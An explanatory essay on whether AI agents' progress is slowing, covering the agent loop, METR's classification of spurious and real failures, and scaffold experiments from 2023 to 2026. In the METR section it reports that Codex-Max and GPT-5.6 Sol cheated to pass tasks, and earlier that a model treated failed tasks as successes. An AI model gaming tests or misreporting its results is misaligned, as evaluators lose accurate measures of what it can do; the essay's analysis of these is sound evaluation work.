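# Are AI agents slowing down? The end of the easy fixes, and what an agentic AI winter would look like

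## What AI agents are, and the argument that their easy gains are used up

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It chooses an action, the program carries the action out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Developers use agents for work that takes many steps, such as repairing software, searching the web and building spreadsheets. The AI company Anthropic, in its guidance for developers, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. It calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance. Sellers use the word "agent" more loosely. According to *Frontier Radar #1*, The Decoder's newsletter survey of agents in early 2026, Microsoft spent months applying the label to little more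 than prompt templates.

Early agents like AutoGPT (2023) often failed for trivial reasons, such as formatting a command badly, misusing a tool or abandoning a task too soon. Developers fixed many of these faults, and agents improved quickly. Some observers now think that the easy fixes are nearly used up and that progress must slow as a result.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a programmer has a function that counts the days between two dates, and one of its tests fails. The test checks the number of days from 28 February to 1 March 2024, a leap year. The correct answer is 2, but the function returns 1. The programmer asks an agent to fix it.

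The program around the model first assembles a prompt, the text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex contains general instructions, a description of each available tool, rules about which folders the agent may change, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. A sensible first call here would name the shell, the tool that runs commands on the computer, and give the command that runs the tests. The model can't run the command itself, so the program runs it, adds the output ("expected 2, got 1") to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.

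The next call might open the file, where the code sets February to 28 days in every year. Another call replaces that line with one that checks for leap years, and another reruns the tests, which now pass. The model then writes a message describing the change. Because this message contains no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the programmer. In a test of agents, the agent submits its work at this point.

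Real tasks usually run longer. Anthropic built a coding agent around its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and described a bug fix that took it 12 steps. The model looked over the project, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, ran it, edited the source code and reran the script before submitting. Some other tasks took more than 100 turns. Every result makes the prompt longer, so a long attempt can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle at once. Some of Anthropic's attempts ended that way.

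The agent could fail the leap-year task at several points. If the model leaves a bracket out of its first tool call, the program cannot parse the command, so nothing runs. Unless the program returns an error message and lets the model try again, the attempt ends before the agent has opened the file.

A model can format a call correctly and still use the tool wrongly. In Anthropic's agent, the model sometimes gave wrong relative file paths after the agent had moved out of the project's main directory. On the leap-year task, this mistake would send the edit to a file that does not exist. Anthropic fixed the problem by making the editing tool accept only absolute paths, which point to the same file from any directory.

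A reasoning error is harder to catch. The model might open the right file and use the editing tool correctly, but write code that gives every February 29 days. The failing test would pass and the model would submit its fix, but the function would now be wrong for 2023 and 2025. Anthropic found related mistakes by its model, which could not see the tests that decided its score and often treated a failed task as a success. In some of these cases, it had patched a symptom when the code needed a deeper change. A clearer tool description would not have prevented that. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that works across tasks, and "real" if it has no obvious fix.

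Developers can work on such failures in two places. One is the scaffold, which many companies call a harness. This is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and error handling. The rule about absolute paths was a change to the scaffold. So was compaction in Codex, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter stand-in before the context window fills up. Bolin writes that users had to start compaction by hand in an early version, and that Codex now does it automatically.

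The other place is the model itself. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and prepares it to follow instructions, use tools and solve tasks. Much of it uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call a practice task and its scoring an RL environment.

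Developers check whether a change has helped by running the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic used SWE-bench, which takes real problem reports from open-source Python projects and scores each solution with the tests that accompanied the human programmer's fix. The "Verified" version keeps 500 problems that human reviewers judged solvable. Anthropic's agent solved 49% of them, and the previous best was 45%. The score measures the model and scaffold together, and Anthropic notes that the same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. A rising score could therefore come from a better model, a better scaffold, or both.

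### The argument and who holds its parts

The case for a slowdown runs as follows:

1. Many failures of early agents were simple.
2. Fixing a simple failure brings a gain only once.
3. Developers have now fixed most of the simple failures.
4. The failures that remain are harder.
5. So agents will improve more slowly.

The parts of this argument come from people who disagree on a good deal else, and the evidence for them is uneven.

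Simple failures are well documented. Anthropic built the tools, watched how the model misused them and rewrote the descriptions in response. But it reports a few examples without counts, which can't establish that simple failures made up a large share of the total. METR provides better evidence because it sorted agents' failures by kind in 2024 and 2025 and counted them.

A small calculation shows why a fix might help only once. Assume that an agent makes a fatal simple mistake in 2% of its steps and a fatal hard one in 1%, and that each step is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is then about 0.97ⁿ, which falls to one half at 23 steps. Without the simple mistakes the chance is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at 69 steps. The agent can now handle tasks three times as long, a large jump, and simple mistakes have nothing further to contribute. (Real agents recover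 from some of their mistakes, so the figures are only illustrative.)

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase "fixed-size improvement" for gains of this sort, though he applies it to certain training methods and longer written reasoning, not to the repair of formatting errors. The most direct way to test whether the gains are one-time is to keep a model unchanged and repeatedly improve the scaffold around it. If the premise is right, each round should add less than the last.

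It is less clear whether developers have already fixed most of the simple failures. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to ask what they can stop doing as models improve, and says the 49% score needed only a command line and a text editor. This fits the premise, since a scaffold that needs fewer parts has fewer faults left to correct. In *What I talk about when I talk about agentic AI*, von Csefalvay worries about running out of gains once the easy ones are gone, but he places that moment in the future.

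The supply of simple failures can also grow, because developers who give agents a new kind of work are likely to meet new simple faults. Anthropic's 2024 agent could not view image files, which made tasks involving the plotting library Matplotlib especially difficult. The company described this as low-hanging fruit. The easy gains may therefore be used up in editing Python code but not in operating a web browser. Relevant evidence would include the share of failures that are simple in successive models and the gains that new scaffolds still bring.

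Ruthenis makes the most developed argument that the remaining failures are harder. He wrote in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 were new, and argued that no known method of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence. In his view, a model is competent only at isolated problems whose solutions were in its training data, and at close variants of them. It can therefore succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could do the second. Agency, as he defines it, requires staying on target after a task has grown far more complicated than the patterns the model memorised. He thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. His examples were coding agents that broke down once a codebase became complex enough and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops.

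Ruthenis agrees that the remaining problem is hard, but he rejects the claim that quick early gains came before it. He thinks there was never a capable agent held back only by simple faults. If there had been, he argues, even a naive AutoGPT setup would have revealed it in 2023. He takes the "~no improvement" from ever more elaborate scaffolds as evidence for his view.

His evidence is largely his impressions of particular products. In Anthropic's logs, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions where they had repeated one mistake, which is evidence against him on one detail. Anthropic was describing its own product, but the observation is specific. Ruthenis also discounts benchmark gains, including METR's, because test environments are cleaner than real work, so results from messy, realistic tasks would be stronger evidence against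 him than another high benchmark score. He was not fully committed to his model. He expected the rival views to lose their plausibility by the end of 2025, and he allowed that AI systems solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, instead attributes agents' difficulties to a lack of understanding. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, he writes that current agents mimic the words people use when they complete tasks but have no concept of what deleting a database means, and that whether they blunder depends on what they happen to mimic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. Companies now build RL environments that train models to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this work is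 pointless if models will soon learn such skills for themselves.

If Marcus is right, agents should keep making serious blunders even on familiar tasks. Patel's argument suggests that training them on one set of office tasks will not remove the need to train them on the next. The growth of RL and measurements of how consistently agents succeed when they repeat a task are relevant to both predictions.

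Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow unless developers' effort and skill fail to keep up with the harder problems. In the calculation above, halving the rate of hard mistakes from 1% to 0.5% doubles the task length from 69 steps to about 138. A developer who kept halving that rate at a regular pace would see no slowdown.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a reason to expect something like this. Companies constantly shift effort from one source of improvement to another, so the existing trend already includes the effects of some methods running out and others arriving. Redwood made the point against people who expected better RL environments to speed progress up. It applies equally to people who expect progress to slow when one kind of fix runs out, although a replacement is not guaranteed every time. The researcher Nathan Lambert forecast in *Some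 ideas for what comes next (Jun. 2025)*, on his newsletter Interconnects, that progress on agents would be more uneven than progress on models had been, and "often still extremely rapid". The most direct check on who is right about the pace is the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes half the time.

### Plateau, slowdown and rising cost

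People who say that agents are slowing down can mean any of three things. Suppose the best agent has a time horizon of one hour, and the best time horizon has been doubling every four months. In a plateau, the best agent a year later still has a horizon of about an hour. In a slowdown, the horizon still grows but takes longer to double, say eight months. In the third case, the horizon still doubles every four months, but each doubling costs several times as much as the one before.

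A plateau, a slowdown and rising cost each require different evidence. A plateau should become visible after a few new models. A slowdown takes longer to establish, because an ordinary gap between releases looks the same at first. Rising cost does not appear on a chart of ability against time, though it can lead to a slowdown once budgets stop growing.

Ruthenis makes versions of all three claims in one essay. He expects steep diminishing returns from pretraining, the initial training on text, but declines to predict that it will "plateau". He does describe a plateau in one ability when he says that models are still as bad at agency as they were in the GPT-3.5 days. He also raises the problem of cost, suggesting that real-world returns may grow linearly while training costs grow exponentially. Lambert, at Interconnects, expresses a separate doubt, about where progress leads, in the title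 of an October 2026 essay, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*.

How much people use agents is also a poor guide to what agents can do. The Decoder recalls that by December 2025, commentators were calling the promised year of agents a failure because most people were still just chatting with models. The newsletter disagreed, arguing that developers had trained the ability to plan and use tools into the models themselves, where most users did not notice it.

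An AI winter is a loss of funding and interest, so it and a plateau in progress can each happen without the other. ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026* (2026) warns of "something resembling a third AI winter" even though it describes the models as steadily improving, depending on the benchmark. It points to organisations that adopt fleets of agents with no plan for using them. Ruthenis, by contrast, expected little real progress towards autonomy, but would not predict that the bubble would burst in any particular year soon, because the AI companies had plenty of money, some real products and every reason to keep investors interested.

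## METR's sorting of agent failures, 2024 to 2025

METR began sorting the failures of AI agents so that it would not underestimate dangerous models. Testing a model before release shows how it performs in one scaffold with its existing training. After release, many users will try other prompts and tools, and some may train the model further. In guidelines from March 2024, METR sought to estimate the score a model could reach after a moderate amount of such work, which it calls elicitation. The evaluator does a basic round of elicitation, reads the runs that still failed, and judges which failures more elicitation would easily have fixed.

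### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

A failure is spurious if it has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix, which can be a small amount of training data, a change to the scaffold or a bug repair. For example, an agent might submit its answer unchecked although it has used little of its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write during a task. More training could fix this, as could a scaffold that shows the agent its remaining budget and reminds it to check. Refusals on ethical grounds also count as spurious, as do faults in the test itself, such as a wrong scoring script or ambiguous instructions.

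For bad habits of this kind, METR also requires that an attentive person with no expert knowledge can spot and correct the mistake, and that GPT-4 can be trained to recognise it with high accuracy. The mistake must recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes a task is easier than it is. If a model guesses too low on some tasks and too high on others, METR treats its poor estimates as a real failure.

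METR calls a failure "real" if it has no obvious fix. Its examples include reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept and having trouble using information from earlier in a long run. A failure caused by the scaffold can also count as real if the right tool would take a lot of work to design, so a real failure is not always a permanent limit of the model.

Tradeoffs are easy to fix on any one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. An agent that checks every step for mistakes may run out of budget before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help it finish, but would hurt it on tasks where one small mistake means failure.

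An evaluator who follows the guidelines leaves real failures in the final score and removes the spurious ones. For a spurious failure, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run by hand, or count the run as a success. Failures classed as tradeoffs can be treated as either real or spurious.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the classes were natural groups or that they behaved as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

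### How GPT-4o failed

METR then applied the classes to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It gave the model 77 tasks from 30 families, covering software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning, research and reasoning. The shortest was a factual question that took a person with access to Wikipedia about a minute. One of the longer tasks, training a model to classify monkey species from sound files, took people nearly 16 hours. The scaffold was a simple loop with a command line, Python and a command for submitting an answer. The agent attempted each task ten times.

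Trained annotators read 152 of the failed runs and picked the most important mistake in each. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. If the runs were independent, sampling error alone would put the spurious share between roughly 43% and 59%. Picking one mistake per run adds uncertainty that is harder to measure, because a long run can contain several mistakes and annotators may disagree about which was most important.

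METR also labelled each mistake by type. The five commonest of its seventeen types made up about 74% of the total:

| Type of mistake | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | 43 | The agent drew an invalid conclusion while deciding what to do next |
| Bad plan | 25 | Its overall plan had an important flaw |
| Early return | 18 | It submitted an answer too soon, with much of its budget unused |
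| Bad code | 15 | Its code had syntax errors or did not do what the agent intended |
| Misread observation | 12 | It misunderstood a result, for example by taking a failed script for a successful one |

METR has no separate category for badly formatted tool calls, although syntax errors in code come close. Bad reasoning and bad plans together account for 68 runs. GPT-4o sometimes misused its tools. In one run it sent a shell command to the Python tool, got nothing useful back and returned to valid commands. METR found that such slips generally had no obvious effect on how a run ended. But one run broke down after the agent filled a tool call with blank characters, a formatting fault that METR noted simple error handling would have dealt with.

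In the simple failures that mattered more, the agent often gave up too soon. On one of the easiest tasks, GPT-4o had to find the word behind a given hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the word. It wrote a program to try combinations of letters, and when that single attempt found nothing, it submitted "fence" as a guess.

METR's spurious class also includes much more than faults of this kind. Bad reasoning, bad plans, bad code and misread observations account for 95 of the 152 mistakes, leaving 57 of all other types. Even if all 57 were spurious, at least 21 of the 78 spurious mistakes must have been errors of reasoning, planning, coding or interpretation. METR judged the spurious mistakes fixable, which is a weaker claim than calling them trivial. It also knew of no simple change a developer could make within a few hours that would have substantially improved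 the agent. The finding that half of GPT-4o's failures were spurious supports the premise that many early failures were fixable, but it is weaker evidence that they came from slips with brackets and file paths.

### Repairing ten failed runs

METR tested on a small scale whether failures labelled as fixable could be fixed. It chose ten failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that nothing in its earlier reasoning supported. In one run of this type, the agent wrote a program to decrypt a hidden password, then submitted an invented password without running the program.

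METR showed GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4o, twenty cases and asked whether the last action followed from the reasoning before it. GPT-4-Turbo identified the unsupported action every time, so a scaffold could in principle have caught these mistakes automatically.

For the experiment, METR made the corrections by hand. It rewound each run to the point of the mistake, had the model generate several possible next actions, and continued with the first one that did not make an unsupported jump. METR repeated this if the agent made another such jump. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

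Six still failed, and in three of those the agent repeated the same action, or a slight variation on it, until its budget ran out. Repetitive behaviour is on METR's list of spurious failures, so fixing one simple fault had exposed another. Under the guidelines, an evaluator may stop working on the harder failures after the five most important causes if new kinds keep appearing.

The experiment gives a rough idea of what such repairs are worth. Let *p* be the agent's success rate, *f* the share of its failures that are spurious, and *s* the chance that a run succeeds after someone repairs its spurious mistake. With repairs, the success rate becomes

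*p* + (1 − *p*)*fs*.

If the agent completes 40% of its tasks, with *f* = 0.51 and *s* = 0.4, the rate rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.4, or about 0.52. The gain is substantial but comes only once, because *f* is then zero.

The value of *s* is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from ten runs with a single type of mistake, on tasks where METR already expected spurious failures. Four of the ten succeeded, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.74, which would put the new success rate between 44% and 63%. A METR researcher later estimated, from experience with earlier models, that a small amount of effort could fix about half of the issues METR calls spurious, which is close to 0.4. If an evaluator instead counts every spurious failure as a success, as the guidelines permit, *s* becomes 1. That is useful for a cautious upper estimate of a model's danger,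 but it overstates what developers gain from the repairs.

### Failures in later models

The spurious share seems to have risen at first, though it should have fallen with each new model if developers were steadily using up the easy fixes. Second-hand reports put it at about 70% for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. METR's staff saw large improvements in o1-preview as an agent after only a few days of work on it, and many fixable failures remained.

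The share of failures that are spurious can rise even as their number falls. An agent that fails 60% of its tasks, with 51% of those failures spurious, loses about 31% of all its tasks to spurious failures. An agent that fails 40%, with 70% of those failures spurious, loses 28%. Better reasoning reduces real failures, so spurious ones make up more of those that remain.

New models can also bring new faults. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for AI safety, tested an early version of o1, the full model that followed o1-preview, and had to work around problems with its tool calls and output format. People associate such trivial errors with the agents of 2023, but they also appeared in one of the most advanced models of late 2024.

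METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorts 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 by type of failure. Runs that failed because the model repeated failed actions fell from 12 to 2, while those in which it abandoned the task too early rose from 8 to 16. Errors of reasoning or mental arithmetic went from 6 to 7, and poor planning or choice of tools from 4 to 6.

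Kwa and colleagues did not classify failures as spurious or real, but METR's guidelines list both repetitive behaviour and giving up with budget to spare as spurious. By that standard, 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32 were spurious. Repetition had almost disappeared in o1, and giving up early had taken its place. The comparison is loose because o1 completed more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Giving up on a very hard task may reflect a real limit, since the agent may have had no useful idea left to try.

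Second-hand reports put the spurious share at roughly 25% to 35% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Many of these spurious failures seem to have had little to do with the agent. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it read many of the failed runs by an early version of the model, as it had done for GPT-5. It found that some failures were real and traced the spurious ones to broken tasks. Some of these tasks assumed that the agent had tools or access it lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions.

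METR then removed seven problematic tasks and recalculated both models' time horizons, which each rose by about 28%. Since the tasks held back both models equally, the problem was probably in the tasks. It is uncertain how much of the 25% to 35% for GPT-5 was due to the tasks and how much to the agent, but if most was due to the tasks, simple mistakes by the agent had become rare on this set of tests. For GPT-4o, however, the annotators had been looking for the agent's mistakes, so the drop from 51% to about 30% probably understates the improvement.

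METR calls its removal of tasks "a highly biased procedure" because it examined only failed runs. It could therefore find broken tasks that wrongly failed the agent but not those that wrongly passed it, so the correction could only raise the estimated time horizon. Removing the seven tasks raised the estimate for Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a small change compared with the original 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

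METR's decision about how to score cheating changed the estimate more. METR found 14 runs in which Codex-Max had unambiguously cheated to pass a task, about 4% of the runs it checked. Counting these runs as failures lowered the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. In June 2026 the same decision lowered METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, from more than 270 hours to 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). An agent that cheats has often understood the test well, so its failure is different in kind from a malformed tool call.

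### How much of the later growth the fixes explain

GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A forum commentator, tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, gives 2 hours 41 minutes without its spurious failures, which is 1.18 times as long, or about a quarter of a doubling. The 28% rise from METR's removal of seven tasks is a little more than a third of a doubling. Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the first correction equals about seven weeks of progress and the second about eleven.

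These figures measure how much GPT-5 could still gain from simple fixes. Assessing the growth before GPT-5 requires knowing how much GPT-4o could gain from them in 2024. The two models came out fifteen months apart, enough time for slightly more than two doublings at 207 days each, or slightly more than three at the faster pace of 143 days suggested by the 2024 models. The higher number is more plausible because OpenAI's o3, released between GPT-4o and GPT-5, was already above the long-run trend.

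The patching experiment allows a rough comparison. With *f* = 0.51 and *s* = 0.4, repairs rescue about 20% of failed runs. A repaired agent then reaches 50% success on tasks where the unrepaired agent reached 37%. Converting this into task length requires knowing how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. At that rate, tasks with 37% success are 1.7 to 2 times as long as those with 50%. Removing GPT-4o's spurious failures would therefore have at most roughly doubled its horizon.

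The result depends heavily on *s*. If a second round of repairs had also rescued the three runs that ended in loops, *s* would have been 0.7, and the same calculation would give about two doublings. But the calculation assumes that repairs rescue the same share of failures at every task length, which is too generous for long tasks. Even with *s* at 0.4, it implies that the repaired agent would complete a fifth of the tasks that the unrepaired agent has no chance of completing. A single doubling is the more reasonable estimate. Simple faults were common in 2024, but removing them probably accounts for less than half of the growth up to GPT-5.

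Growth also continued after the agent's own simple faults became rare. METR judged Codex-Max an on-trend improvement over GPT-5, but one model with such a wide confidence interval cannot show whether the pace had changed. Some of the change in the spurious share of failures may reflect the choice of tasks, because GPT-4o's failures came from a set of 77 tasks and GPT-5's and Codex-Max's came from a suite of 170. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since moved to an even larger suite.

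Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. These improvements address more than one of METR's classes of failure. An agent that adapts to its mistakes stops repeating failed actions, which would count as removing a spurious failure under the guidelines, while better logical reasoning removes real failures. Developers may well have achieved both with the same training.

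Whether a failure counts as real or spurious also depends on the training methods available, because a fix can become obvious once someone finds a way to train for it. In March 2024 the guidelines listed losing track of the goal and trouble with earlier information as real failures. If a developer can now reduce either one by training on long tasks, it becomes closer to a spurious failure, even though the model's behaviour in the old runs is the same. GPT-4o's 68 real failures were hard to fix with the methods of 2024, but we can't tell from that count alone how long they stayed hard to fix.

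## Changing the software around an unchanged model, 2023 to 2026

METR's counts of spurious failures depend on annotators judging which mistakes would be easy to fix. Experiments that change only the scaffold directly measure how much performance improves. If the easy fixes are used up, that improvement should be small for a current model.

### Training against tools, March 2024

In March 2024 METR measured how much it could improve agents built on OpenAI's 2023 models. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and factual questions. The basic scaffold gave the model a short prompt and two tools, Bash and Python.

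In this scaffold the raw GPT-4, trained only to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release of GPT-4, which added OpenAI's post-training, completed 30%. METR then kept the June release and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's format for tool calls, then added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best. With all three changes, the agent completed 38%.

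The scaffold's eight-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about six points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. Post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 25 points may be an overestimate. Even so, most of the early improvement on these tasks came from training the model rather than repairing the software around it.

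A poor scaffold could still lower an agent's performance a lot. METR ran the same model in AutoGPT and in a version of ReAct, another early agent design, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic loop. Developers who started from AutoGPT in 2023 therefore had more to gain from simple fixes than METR did.

### Better commands and guaranteed formats, 2024

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) got a clearer gain by designing commands for a language model instead of giving it the ones programmers use. Their search command returned a short list of matching files, their file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and their editor rejected any change that introduced a syntax error. On 300 problems from SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with these commands and 11.0% with an ordinary command line.

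They then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No search command | 15.7% |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Full history kept, instead of only the last five results | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows its matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |

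A difference of three points is only nine of the 300 problems and could be chance. Losses of five points or more are less likely to be chance. The agent did worse when it saw search results one at a time than when it had no search command, because it tended to page through every match and use up its budget.

Even with the complete interface, about 52% of runs contained at least one failed edit. An agent that set out to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. A small formatting mistake could therefore keep the agent from ever completing the edit.

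In August 2024, OpenAI released Structured Outputs, which prevents formatting mistakes as the model writes. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields a tool call must contain and the type of value in each. OpenAI's software turns the schema into a grammar and, before each choice, rules out every token that would break it. With Structured Outputs, the model in the leap-year task could no longer leave a bracket out of its tool call. It could still give the path of a file that does not exist, because the schema controls only the form of the call.

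On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, the June 2023 GPT-4 followed the schema less than 40% of the time. A new version of GPT-4o reached 93% through training alone and 100% with the constraint. The constraint added seven points to the newer model's score but would have added more than 60 to the older one's. By the time the software was ready, training had already made most of the improvement.

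### How an agent edits a file, February 2026

Eighteen months later, editing still depended on the scaffold. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026), by the security researcher Can Bölük, compares three editing tools across 16 models in his open-source coding agent.

The three tools differ in what the model must write to make an edit. With "patch", the format OpenAI uses in Codex, the model lists the lines to remove and add in a strict format. With "replace", which Claude Code uses, the model copies out the old text exactly, including every space, and then writes the new text. If the copy is off by one space, or the same text appears twice in the file, the tool rejects the edit. Bölük's format, "hashline", puts a number and a two- or three-character code computed from the line's contents in front of each line the agent reads. To correct February in the leap-year task,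 the model would cite the line's number and code and write only the new line. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the code should no longer match, and the tool rejects the edit.

Bölük took files from the React codebase, planted small bugs such as a flipped true/false value or a missing check, and described each bug in plain English. Every model attempted 180 such tasks three times with each tool. Patch was the worst format for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat replace for most of them. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 improved the most, from 6.7% with patch to 68.3% with hashline. Grok 4 Fast used 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer kept retrying failed edits.

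The tenfold rise is a poor guide to what developers could gain, since few would choose to run Grok with a format designed for OpenAI's models. A better comparison is with replace, which many coding agents already use. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, 5.0 points higher than with replace. If all 540 attempts with each tool were independent, the range for that gain, allowing for sampling error, would be about zero to ten points.

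The tasks also favour a good editing tool. The bugs were mechanical, the description named the file and the function, and the score depended on restoring the original file, so almost the only difficulty left was making the edit. Editing is a smaller part of a task that takes a person several hours. Bölük was also testing his own invention, although he published the code and the results of each run. Still, his test establishes that a formatting problem familiar from 2024 held back some models in 2026, and that about $300 of benchmarking was enough to find an improvement.

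### Stopping too soon, June 2026

Other experiments in 2026 changed how long an agent keeps working. In one set, Claude Opus 4.6 had to discover a hidden judge's tastes by writing instructions for a smaller model that composed poems. The agent used a fixed budget to get scores from the judge and revised its instructions. Left to itself, it used a smaller share of the budget as the budget grew. Giving up with budget left is one of the faults METR listed as spurious in 2024, and it appeared again in this model, which was two years newer.

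Researchers tried several remedies for this. One added a note to the prompt saying that the task was learnable and near-perfect scores were possible, with some general advice on how to search. Another, called handoff, ended the agent's run whenever it submitted an answer and started a new agent with the saved files and a summary written by the previous one. Together, the note and handoff roughly doubled the final score at every budget. Adding only the sentence about learnability raised the score of GPT-5.5, a model from another company, from 0.133 to 0.412 on the study's scale.

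Cruder methods did worse. When the scaffold answered each submission by telling the agent to work harder, the agent eventually declared in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas, with more than half the budget left on average. When the scaffold kept the run going until the agent had used 95% of its budget, the agent requested large batches of scores for instructions it had already tested and didn't learn much from them.

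Handoff probably helped because it emptied the context window. Compaction (summarising old text) every 40,000 tokens also helped. At a smaller budget, both methods led the agent to use about 2.4 times as many tokens for the same number of scores, so some of the improvement came from more computation. The note about learnability has a different weakness, because it gave the agent a true and useful fact that a person facing a new problem would not usually have. A doubling on poems written for a hidden judge may not carry over to other work, but the changes were simple and the model was recent.

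### Two scores for one model, September 2026

The largest recent effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar turn-based games. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work the game out again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. These changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

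ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, then tried both approaches on GPT-6 Astra and published the results in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

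ARC Prize scores single runs rather than averages, but this gap is too large to be due to chance. Across six reasoning-effort settings, the adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and the Standard scores from 17.5% to 62.7%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra in the adapter beat its best Standard score by 34 points.

The gap is weaker evidence of untapped gains than its size suggests. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, so people using those products already had the benefit. The Standard harness removes a form of memory that Astra was trained to use. ARC Prize gives every company's model the same minimal interface to make comparison fair, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Developers outside OpenAI could gain from the change if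 their software still discards reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any of them can call.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses also distorts the pace of progress. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, a gain of about 55 points in two months. That is more than the 37 points Astra gained from the change of harness.

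### New bottlenecks, or fixes that training absorbs

These experiments may show that simple faults keep recurring in new forms. The most helpful changes in 2024 were mostly to commands, file views and edits. Two years later, the largest gains came from managing memory and keeping the agent working. Longer tasks partly explain the shift. A 12-step bug fix seldom fills a context window, so the scaffold's method of shortening the history hardly matters. In a game that runs to hundreds of actions, shortening the history badly can destroy what the agent has learned. If each generation of models takes on longer tasks, faults will appear that earlier agents did not run long enough to encounter.

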